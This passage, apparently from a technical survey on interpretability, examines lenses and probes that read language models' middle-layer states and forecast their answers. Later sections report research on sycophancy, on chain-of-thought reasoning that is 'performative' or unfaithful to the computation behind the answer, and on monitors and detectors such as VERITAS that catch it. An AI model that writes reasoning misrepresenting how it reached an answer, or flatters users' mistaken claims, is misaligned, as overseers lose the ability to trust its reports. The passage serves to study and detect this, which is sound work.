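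For a state in the middle of a chain of thought, the baseline should also be given the reasoning so far. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that probes for a model's decision beat a text-only classifier modestly before the reasoning and substantially after it, and concluded that information about the decision becomes represented during the reasoning. But if the classifier was given only the prompt, the probe may have gained because its state drew on more text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared its probe with classifiers that were also given the visible reasoning. After 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model had not yet stated an answer, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758. Across different questions, however, it did not beat every classifier that used the text.

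## Why do middle layers predict one thing and the model output another?

A lens's prediction sometimes differs from the model's output because the lens misreads the middle state, as happens with the logit lens's bias and drift. But even a perfectly accurate lens would sometimes give a different prediction, because later layers can change what the middle layers predict. They may copy a label from the prompt, bring in information the earlier layers lacked, or cancel something an earlier layer wrote. Whether the middle-layer prediction deserves more trust than the output depends on which of these happened.

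### Wrong examples in the prompt

The best-known case involves prompts that contain mistakes. A *few-shot* prompt shows the model some solved examples before the question. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) compared few-shot prompts with correct labels to ones in which every label was wrong. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule. In a sentiment task, for instance, every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". The tests covered 14 text-classification datasets and 11 models of up to 20 billion parameters, with up to 40 examples in a prompt.

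Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's choice of label at every layer. In tasks with two labels, they compared each label's probability with its own median over the dataset, so a lens that was biased towards "positive" on every review would score no better than chance.

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect examples. It then diverged at a few *critical layers*, which were nearly the same on every dataset. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. From there on, accuracy tended to rise with correct examples and fall with incorrect ones. The researchers call the late fall *overthinking*, and they tested how much accuracy they could recover by skipping the later layers:

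| Model | Wrong examples, all layers | Wrong examples, stopped early | Correct examples, all layers | Correct examples, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (after layer 30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J (after layer 16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX (after layer 32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 percentage points, so only GPT-J's 10-point gain is clear from these averages. Even in GPT-J, the two kinds of prompt were already 16 points apart at layer 16, compared with 28 at the output, so the wrong examples had affected the prediction well before the layer where stopping helped.

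Some of the gain could also come from middle layers not yet having copied the wrong labels. With two labels, random guessing scores 50% and copying wrong labels scores less, so these layers could score higher than the output without containing the right answer. This is unlikely for SST-2, a set of film reviews. Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B", again assigned wrongly. Accuracy still fell in the late layers, but the middle layers beat chance only with the meaningful labels, so on this dataset, at least, their predictions did favour the right answer.

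The late fall in accuracy seems to come mainly from *attention heads*, the parallel units in a layer's attention part. Removing only the late heads raised GPT-J's accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing only the late multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) raised it to 38.0%. Some of these heads, called *false induction heads*, attend to the labels of earlier examples of the same class and make the model more likely to output them. In a toy task that labelled vegetables as "sport", one such head attended from "beet" to the word "sport" after earlier vegetables. The researchers used only the toy task to pick five of these heads, about 1% of GPT-J's total. Across the 14 real datasets, removing these five heads shrank the difference in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads had little effect.

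*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) also found overthinking on every task it tested. When the prompt contained harmful examples, a model that stopped early beat the full model on most of the datasets, over a wide range of stopping thresholds.

In the closest parallel on newer models, *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave models eight examples all labelled "cat" and then described a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5, chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" on nearly 100% of the questions at layers 9 to 11, and on none of them by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

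The drop in output accuracy is convincing, but the middle-layer reading is less so. Every scored question was about a dog, so a lens biased towards "dog" on any prompt at those layers would also reach 100%. When the examples had balanced, correct labels, accuracy still fell from about 100% to 49%, although nothing in the prompt was misleading. That looks like a default bias towards "dog", and the comparison with the median in *Overthinking the Truth* would have removed it. Liu also replaced attention outputs at five layers with those from the balanced prompts, which recovered 89% of the lost probability. This is good evidence that those five layers carry the effect of the examples, but it doesn't show that layers 9 to 11 had computed the answer.

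### A letter count that never reaches the output

Language models are often bad at counting the letters in a word. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the answer was always 1, 2 or 3. Most models scored close to the 33% that guessing would give. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

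Linear probes could nevertheless recover the right count from the models' states. At the last token of the word, they were more than 80% accurate at most layers on words that were not in their training data. They also worked when the model went on to give the wrong answer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, their accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80% at every layer.

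Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that each model got wrong. They subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual answer, and found that this gap widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the final layer's attention heads added 9, and its MLP added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was smaller, about 7.5 points, and nearly all of it came from the final MLP. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern. Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components suppress the correct count.

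However, the gap can widen without suppression. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 0.02 and the correct "2" a probability of 0.01 at a middle layer, and the final output gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The gap grows from 0.01 to 0.3, but the correct answer becomes thirty times more probable and the odds between the two stay at 2 to 1. The gap also had to end up positive because the sample contained only wrong answers.

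Activation patching gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers took the output of one head in Qwen's last layer from a run on the original prompt and inserted it into a run on an altered prompt. This made the original prompt's correct count less favoured, so that head seems to work against the right answer. But the evidence that the count was present comes from probes trained to find it, mostly at the position of the word itself. The model's state there can contain the count even if the count was never the model's leading prediction.

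A model may also suppress a word in its late layers because the user asked it to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a 28-layer model that was told not to use a particular word, and tracked that word's probability with the logit lens. The model obeyed on some prompts and used the word anyway on others. In both groups, the word's probability stayed near zero until layer 21. Without the instruction, it then rose almost identically in the two groups. With the instruction, the groups separated only in the last few layers. Stopping at an earlier layer would be a mistake here because it would skip the only layers where the instruction takes effect.

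### Common words come first

Most disagreements at the earliest layers occur simply because the state does not yet contain much information. That would explain why Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens starts with very common words in Pythia-6.9B and that the final layer replaces about 80% of them. When the first-layer prediction was not one of the 100 most common tokens, the final layer replaced it almost every time. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern.

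When a later layer replaces an early guess of "the", that therefore isn't evidence that the model revised an earlier conclusion. But 20% of common early guesses survive, which is more than someone would get right by always guessing "the". The state therefore probably already holds some useful information, presumably about which words tend to follow the current one.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave models exam questions with the options A to D, and reviews to label "positive" or "negative". The valid options rose to the top of the tuned-lens ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer, so a middle-layer "positive" from this model is weak evidence of the review's sentiment. A researcher who tested only positive reviews could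 easily conclude that the model had already classified them by the middle layers.

A patching experiment supports the two-stage division without using the lens. The researchers took the state at the last position of a review prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an exam-question prompt. When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. At a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The early state did not yet determine what kind of answer the model would give, and the remaining layers could still get this from the rest of the prompt. The tuned lens predicted the layer of the switch well in three of the four models, but failed in Llama-3-8B, where "neutral" ranked highly at middle layers although it was not one of the options.

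### Adding 4 and taking it away

To find out which part of a model raised or lowered a prediction, researchers often use *direct logit attribution*. It applies the unembedding to the output of a single component, such as one attention head, instead of the whole residual stream. The final state is the sum of what all the components wrote. If we hold the scale of the final normalisation fixed, a token's logit is therefore also a sum, apart from a constant:

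logit of token t = Σ (cᵢ · u_t) / s

Here cᵢ is component i's output, u_t is the token's row in the unembedding (with the normalisation's fixed weights folded in), and s is the normalisation's scale. Each term is the component's *direct effect* on the token. It leaves out any effect the component has by changing what later components do.

Suppose an attention head adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and a later layer subtracts 4. Direct logit attribution assigns +4 to the head and −4 to the later layer. A logit lens applied between them gives "Paris" about 55 times the odds it would have without the head (e⁴ ≈ 55). The later layer removes this increase.

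The head's overall contribution depends on why the later layer subtracts 4. If the layer reads the head's output and writes its negative, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the final score doesn't change. If the layer would have subtracted 4 anyway, removing the head lowers the score by 4. The attributions are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention.

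Cancelling an earlier output may sound wasteful, but Elhage and colleagues suggested a reason for it. The residual stream has far fewer coordinates than the model has neurons and head outputs, so some components may clear out information once later layers have used it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example of this *erasure* in GELU-4L, a model with only four layers. They measured how much of a head's output b remained in a later state a with the ratio

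a · b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if all of b is still there and 0 if none is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention part of the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first head's output.

The researchers then removed the first head's output from the information that the erasing heads copy, and the ratio stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure therefore depended on reading the first head's output, as in the version of the example where removing the head changes nothing.

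They also looked for prompts on which this would mislead. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution credits the first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its attribution stayed about the same. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text, because its output happens to point partly in that word's direction. Four other heads with high attributions on the test prompts lost much of that attribution when their input was replaced in the same way, as one would expect if they were responding to the prompt.

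Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers and combining attribution with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in a very small model, so it doesn't establish how common erasure is, but it shows that a word can appear in a middle-layer readout as a by-product of information the model stores for another purpose. A tuned lens might well hide this word, since its learned constant can subtract anything that the later layers remove on every prompt.

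### Later layers that compensate

Erasure is often partial. Say that the head adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and a later layer reads this and subtracts 2.8, leaving 1.2. If we remove the head, both changes disappear and the score falls by 1.2. The head's direct effect was 4, so it looks as if something had made up for the missing 2.8. Researchers call this *self-repair* and measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect = −1.2 − (−4) = 2.8

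Self-repair can also come from a backup component that does little until another component is removed. In both cases, ablation makes the removed component look less important than its direct effect suggests.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both patterns in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

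*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single heads from several models on ordinary text. It also found self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from one token to the next. Sometimes the right token's logit even rose after the removal. Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the state vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining logits. If the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplied 0.5, and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the new logit is about 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, without any change in how later layers behave. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

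They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, at least in the setting they studied. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge factual statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value of +1 to the value for the opposite verdict at −1. A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay flat and then jump. Most of the later components instead followed a straight line:

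contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal, and a negative γ means that it opposes the signal. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. The opposition was already there in the undisturbed model, so weakening the signal simply weakened what opposed it. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect, perhaps because reversing a signal shortens the state less than deleting it.

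These results cover one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights point towards words for truth and falsehood. Work on other components suggests that constant opposition isn't the whole explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took Pythia-410M and removed up to ten of its information-retrieving heads, one after another. The heads that suppress copied tokens did less and less, as expected if they counteract the retrieval heads, while the backup heads responded more strongly. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response, so the backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the computation.

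*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for such backups by removing the main heads for a task, then measuring how much more important each remaining head becomes. In 11 of 12 test cases, this increase correlated positively with the head's measured share of the repair.

Self-repair makes it harder to test a middle-layer prediction by ablation. If we delete the head that put "Paris" into the stream and the model still outputs "Paris", the prediction may have had no influence, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. Large contributions against the final answer also appear to be normal. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding by Oskin that, across 18 models, contributions against the predicted token typically totalled seven times those in its favour. The model can still output that token because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A drop in a token's score at a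 late layer is therefore not enough to show that something has gone wrong.

### Was the overturned prediction a belief?

Some researchers interpret a middle-layer prediction that later layers overturn as something the model believed but failed to say. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a logit-lens reading the model's "current belief", and Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that a model given wrong examples knows the right answer but says the wrong one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) takes a similar view of *sycophancy*, in which a model endorses a user's mistaken claim. It tracks the correct answer's probability through the layers and swaps late-layer states between prompts with and without the user's opinion.

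Some evidence supports the view that a model's internal state can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. In GPT-J, the middle layers were more accurate than the output, and removing a few copying heads recovered some of the lost accuracy. If the state did not contain the right answer, removing these heads could stop the model from copying wrong labels but could not supply the right one.

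But the model may instead have been partway through combining the evidence. Suppose the wording of a review favours "positive" by 9 to 1, but the examples in the prompt, which label every positive review "negative", favour "negative" by 100 to 1. The combined odds for "positive" are 9 to 100, or a probability of about 8%. A network that processes the review before the examples will show 90% for "positive" in its middle layers, because it has not yet used the examples, and 8% at the output. Given those examples, 8% is a sensible forecast of how the text continues.

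Liu objects that no Bayesian calculation made in a single pass would compute the correct answer and then discard it. This holds for the final result, but intermediate steps can favour an answer that the final result rejects. Liu's other argument is that models also ignore the meaning of the question when the examples carry varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", which should carry no information about the task. The models gave these labels 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. But the labels do indicate what kind of word comes next in this text, and models are trained to predict the next word.

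Studies of sycophancy also give some support to the updating view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often shift towards a claim in the prompt whether or not it is the user's own opinion. When a source presented as reliable contradicted the user, the models more often sided with the source. This looks more like giving claims too much weight than trying to please the user, although the study leaves open whether accommodating the user also plays a part.

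*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's opinion enters the last token's state before the model retrieves any answer, in a form that the logit lens cannot show. So if a lens shows the correct answer first and the user's answer later, we can't infer that the opinion arrived late and displaced a settled belief. The opinion may already have been present when the correct answer appeared, and a later layer may then have turned it into the user's answer.

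*PatchLens* describes the logit lens as showing what the model would output if it had to produce an answer at a given layer. This description is safer than calling the result a "belief", because the full model never has to produce an answer at that layer. We would also expect a belief to affect what the model does elsewhere, and reading a label at one position can't test that.

The late revision sometimes produces the answer the prompt requires. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model pick up an unusual rule from examples, such as addition in which every answer is one too high. It warns that disabling these heads or the false induction heads could harm useful abilities, since they also help with ciphers and base-8 arithmetic. A model that stopped before those heads acted would be more likely to give the ordinary decimal sum, which is the wrong answer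 in a base-8 exercise.

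## Can a readout predict the answer the model will write many tokens later?

The disagreements so far have mostly been between a readout and the model's next token. The answer a user wants may come hundreds of tokens later, which makes it harder to forecast. Such forecasts can fail even when they use the model's own output probabilities, which no lens has distorted.

### The first token and the written answer

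Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by treating the most probable option letter at the first token of the reply as the model's answer. This always produces an answer, even if the model would have started with "Sure" or refused to answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared this answer with the one that the model writes. They tested six chat models of the time and used classifiers to work out which option each written reply chose. These are their results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter:

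| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Mistral 7B v0.1, accuracy measured from the first token and accuracy measured from the written answer differ by less than a percentage point, although the two answers differ on 15% of the questions. A benchmark's average score can therefore be about right even when the first token is a poor predictor of what the model will write on a particular question.

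On survey questions about public issues, the mismatch between first-token and written answers was as high as 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals explain much of this, since the model refused up to 51% of the questions, but some answers also began with a phrase instead of a letter. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method gave "C" about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up, found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompts.

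The first token of a reply can match an option letter without being the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. The paper proposes writing the opening words of the reply for the model, so that the next token has to be the answer.

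These problems still occur in newer models. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that quote a multiple-choice question and ask how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed replies. On 118 of 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most likely first token was a letter, because the model started by answering the quoted question. The five numbers together had a median probability of around 10⁻¹⁵.

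This is easy to miss because the usual scoring method rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one. If "70" has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and "30" has 1 × 10⁻¹⁵, rescaling gives a normal-looking 75% and 25%. Across three Qwen3 models, these rescaled forecasts ranked the questions no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. The forecasts were still weak, and their squared error was slightly worse than that of always guessing 50%.

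Very unlikely tokens can still carry information about a model's judgement, so a tiny total probability doesn't always make a score useless. LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring a model's uncertainty, prompts the model to judge whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True", although the prompt labels the options (A) and (B). On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million in the same three models, and the library's score did slightly worse than chance. But comparing "True" only with "False" gave an AUC of 0.860, almost as good as the 0.868 that Guo and colleagues got by moving the question to a position where the model was about to answer it. We therefore have to test such a score against what it should predict.

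Letting the model write is not always better either, because the written answer can discard distinctions that the probabilities preserve. In the forecasting task, Qwen3-14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages. Averaged over four models, the written forecasts had an AUC 0.077 lower than the probabilities after the added opening words. The written answer is still the right target for predicting what a user will see.

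Researchers still read letters at the answer position, sometimes with sensible precautions. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) had models label news articles real or fake, randomised which letter meant "real", and also checked the top token in the whole vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, that token was the correct letter on 87% of the articles in one dataset, so the model was about to write a letter in most cases. This doesn't show what verdict it would reach after writing out some reasoning.

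### A few tokens ahead

A state can also contain information about tokens after the next one. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how well a single state in GPT-J-6B predicts the next few tokens. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and the state at "in" might already contain information about "York".

One method used linear maps from the state to predict later tokens, much as a tuned lens predicts the next one. Another inserted the state into a run on a different prompt, made of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens. With this learned prompt, states from the middle layers predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of common word pairs. Accuracy for the next token was instead highest at the last layer.

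The 48% figure overstates how well later tokens can be predicted from a single state, because the learned-prompt method also receives the words in between. To predict "York", for example, it receives the state and the word "New", after which "York" is an easy guess. The linear maps use only the state, and at layer 14 they were right between 20% and 30% of the time for most kinds of token, not much more often than the word-pair table. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours predictable text.

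The learned prompt was much more accurate when the model was confident in its own next token. It predicted the token after next correctly 26% of the time when the model gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% of the time when that probability was above 90%. Reading a state may therefore work well for predicting the rest of a set phrase but poorly when the text could continue in several ways.

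### Predicting the answer before or during the reasoning

Forecasting the answer to a problem doesn't require forecasting every word before it. A probe can be trained to predict the final answer directly. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) did this with linear probes on states from before the chain of thought begins. The table shows the AUC of the best probe for each model and task:

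| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Logical deduction is also the task on which these models did worst without a chain of thought and gained most from one. The models probably work out the answers to these problems during the reasoning, so an earlier state can't contain them. On the other tasks, the outcome is predictable from the start. This could be because the model has already reached its answer, or because the question makes the answer obvious to any competent reader. Such probes need a text-only baseline to help distinguish these explanations.

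In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in the model's reasoning, they predicted its eventual choice from A to D in three ways.

One was an *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give the state at each token so far and classifies the weighted combination. Another was *forced answering*, which cuts the reasoning short, inserts the start of the final answer, and reads the probabilities of the four answer letters. The third was a monitor, a separate language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the reasoning so far and either named the answer the model seemed to favour or replied that it was too early to tell.

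For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, the attention probe predicted the model's final answer correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. A linear probe on one token's state was correct 31.9% of the time, barely better than the 28.2% for an attention probe trained on random labels. So information about the answer is present at some tokens, but not in the same form at every token. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe would have wrongly concluded that the answer was unpredictable.

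Here too, the answer could be predicted earlier on easy recall questions than on hard problems. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could name an answer. On GPQA, all three started much lower and improved gradually. The probe, trained only on MMLU, averaged 67.8% on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Model size also mattered. On MMLU, the best probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, presumably because that model could answer fewer of the questions without reasoning.

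Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They measure this as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise, where zero means that they rise at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. This measure partly restates the earlier result, because a probe's accuracy can't rise much if it starts near its maximum, however useful the reasoning is.

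The comparison with the monitor also lacks an important baseline, which is another model that answers after seeing only the question. If that model and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 90% of the questions correctly, they would have to agree on at least 80% of them. The monitor couldn't serve as this baseline because it was told not to solve the question. Its slow start shows that the written reasoning had not yet revealed an answer, but not that the probe found more than a good guesser could get from the question. Forced answering is better evidence that the rest of the reasoning was unnecessary, because the model itself gives the answer without it. When forced answering and the probe disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU reasoning, forced answering was right more often.

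Early forecasts can also be wrong even when the probe's confidence is high. One question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38 the model's written reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

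In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe gave its top answer a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. Those chains contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations and changes of direction per step as the others. The researchers also checked whether the probe consistently shifted just before or just after the text did, but the results varied between models and datasets.

It doesn't matter much why the forecast works if the goal is to save computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

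### Which answer, and will it be right?

Predicting *which* answer a model will give is different from predicting *whether* that answer will be correct. If a model always says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a perfect probe for the answer gives "Sydney", and a perfect probe for correctness gives "wrong". The correctness probe could do well by detecting hard questions, without any information about which answer the model will give.

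*ChainSearch* (2026) found that, in a synthetic search task, linear probes could predict from the model's states at different stages of reasoning whether the final answer would be right. It also cautions that a direction that predicts success may not be the best one for steering the model towards success. LM-Polygraph's "True" score also estimates correctness, but for an answer that has already been written. Text-only baselines matter at least as much here, because the wording of a question often indicates how difficult it is.

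If you can predict a model's answer and have the answer key, you can also predict whether the model will be correct. Benchmarks come with answer keys, so the two predictions are easy to confuse, and one of the most detailed studies of when models settle on an answer confuses them to some extent.

### Dating a model's commitment to an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, from May 2026, tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. It splits each chain of thought into steps and applies the logit lens at the end of each one. If the lens gives the *correct* answer's token a probability above 0.3, the study counts the model as committed. It also checks whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. The main score is the share of steps where these two labels match.

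Suppose the lens probabilities in a six-step chain are 0.05, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the text first states the answer at step 5. By the lens measure, the model commits at step 2, three steps before the text states the answer. The lens and text labels match at steps 1, 5 and 6, so the score is 50%.

The average score was 61.9%. Scores varied far more between benchmarks than between models, from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA to more than 90% for some models on logic and exam questions. The study sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping types and classified 58.0% as "confabulated steps", in which the model supposedly keeps writing reasoning after its answer has settled.

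Two other readouts served as checks on the logit lens. Patchscopes agreed with it on 75.6% of steps at middle layers. On all the remaining steps, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens didn't, so the lens seems to miss commitments rather than report false ones. A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four combinations of model and benchmark.

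The tuned-lens check is weaker than it sounds, partly because the study trained that lens on only 30 examples. If training started from identity maps, as in the original recipe, the tuned lens may have stayed nearly identical to the logit lens. The check also required only that the two lenses fall on the same side of the 0.3 threshold. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 hardly changed the average score, so few steps can have been close enough to it for small differences between the lenses to put them on opposite sides.

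The disagreement with Patchscopes is more informative. Even at the final layer, where the logit lens gives the model's real output, the two methods agreed on only 74.7% of steps, so they must be measuring different things. The logit lens measures whether the model is about to write the answer, but the token after a completed step usually starts a new sentence. In one maths problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived that a sum was at least 16, but the lens still gave "16" a probability of zero. The probability rose to one only when the model wrote its conclusion. The study acknowledges that in such cases the lens may detect when the model states an answer rather than when it knows the solution.

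This also affects the 58.0%. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the lens probability has changed by less than 0.02 since the previous step. The probability does not have to be high, so a step also counts if the text has already stated the answer and the lens probability stays near zero because the model is about to start another sentence. An estimated 85% of the confabulated steps came from chains in which the lens did not reach the answer two or more steps ahead of the text. In a subset of 314 chains, the correct answer's average probability during confabulated steps was 0.85 and the answer never changed, which fits the study's interpretation. But that subset contains fewer than 2% of all the confabulated steps.

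Another problem is that the study tracks only the correct answer. When the model is going to answer incorrectly, the correct answer will often be missing from both the lens readout and the text, and the study counts this as agreement. The model may have settled on the wrong answer at the first step, but the score would not show it.

The study's interventions are more convincing. In 2,088 chains, the researchers cut the reasoning at a confabulated step and had the model answer immediately. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. Some of this difference arises because they chose the step where the lens gave the correct answer the highest probability. In another test, they kept the whole chain but replaced the text of one step with text from an unrelated chain. Replacing a confabulated step changed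 accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing a different step lowered it by about 2 points.

Models often seem to write steps that contribute little to the answer. The effect of cutting at a confabulated step again depends on the task. Compared with a cut nearby, it raised accuracy by 8 points on a logical-deduction benchmark but made practically no difference on competition mathematics or GPQA.

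The ProsQA results are harder to explain. The models answered almost none of the questions correctly without reasoning and more than 94% with it, yet the lens tended to show the answer well before the model wrote it. Perhaps the first few written steps contained most of the reasoning the models needed. The answers also include invented words such as "wumpus", and a word that appears constantly in the reasoning can be a likely next token whether or not the model has chosen it as the answer.

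### Detecting unfaithful reasoning with the Jacobian lens

A mismatch in timing is only one way written reasoning can misrepresent what produced the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a method that uses the Jacobian lens to classify whole chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful, not to predict the answer.

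The method starts with pairs of chains for the same question, one labeled faithful by a benchmark and one labeled unfaithful. The researchers divide each chain into phases, average the model's states within each phase and layer, and subtract the unfaithful average from the faithful one. They then find the words whose J-lens vectors align best with this difference. For a new chain, they measure how strongly the states align with those words' vectors, where in the chain and at which layers they align, and how the alignment changes. A logistic regression uses these measurements to classify the chain as faithful or unfaithful.

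The method's balanced accuracy, averaged over five datasets, was 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. This measure gives both classes equal weight, and guessing scores 0.5. The best competing method for each model scored more than 9 points lower. The paper's reported gain of 28.4% over a language model that judges the written text is relative, and the difference with Qwen3 is about 17 percentage points.

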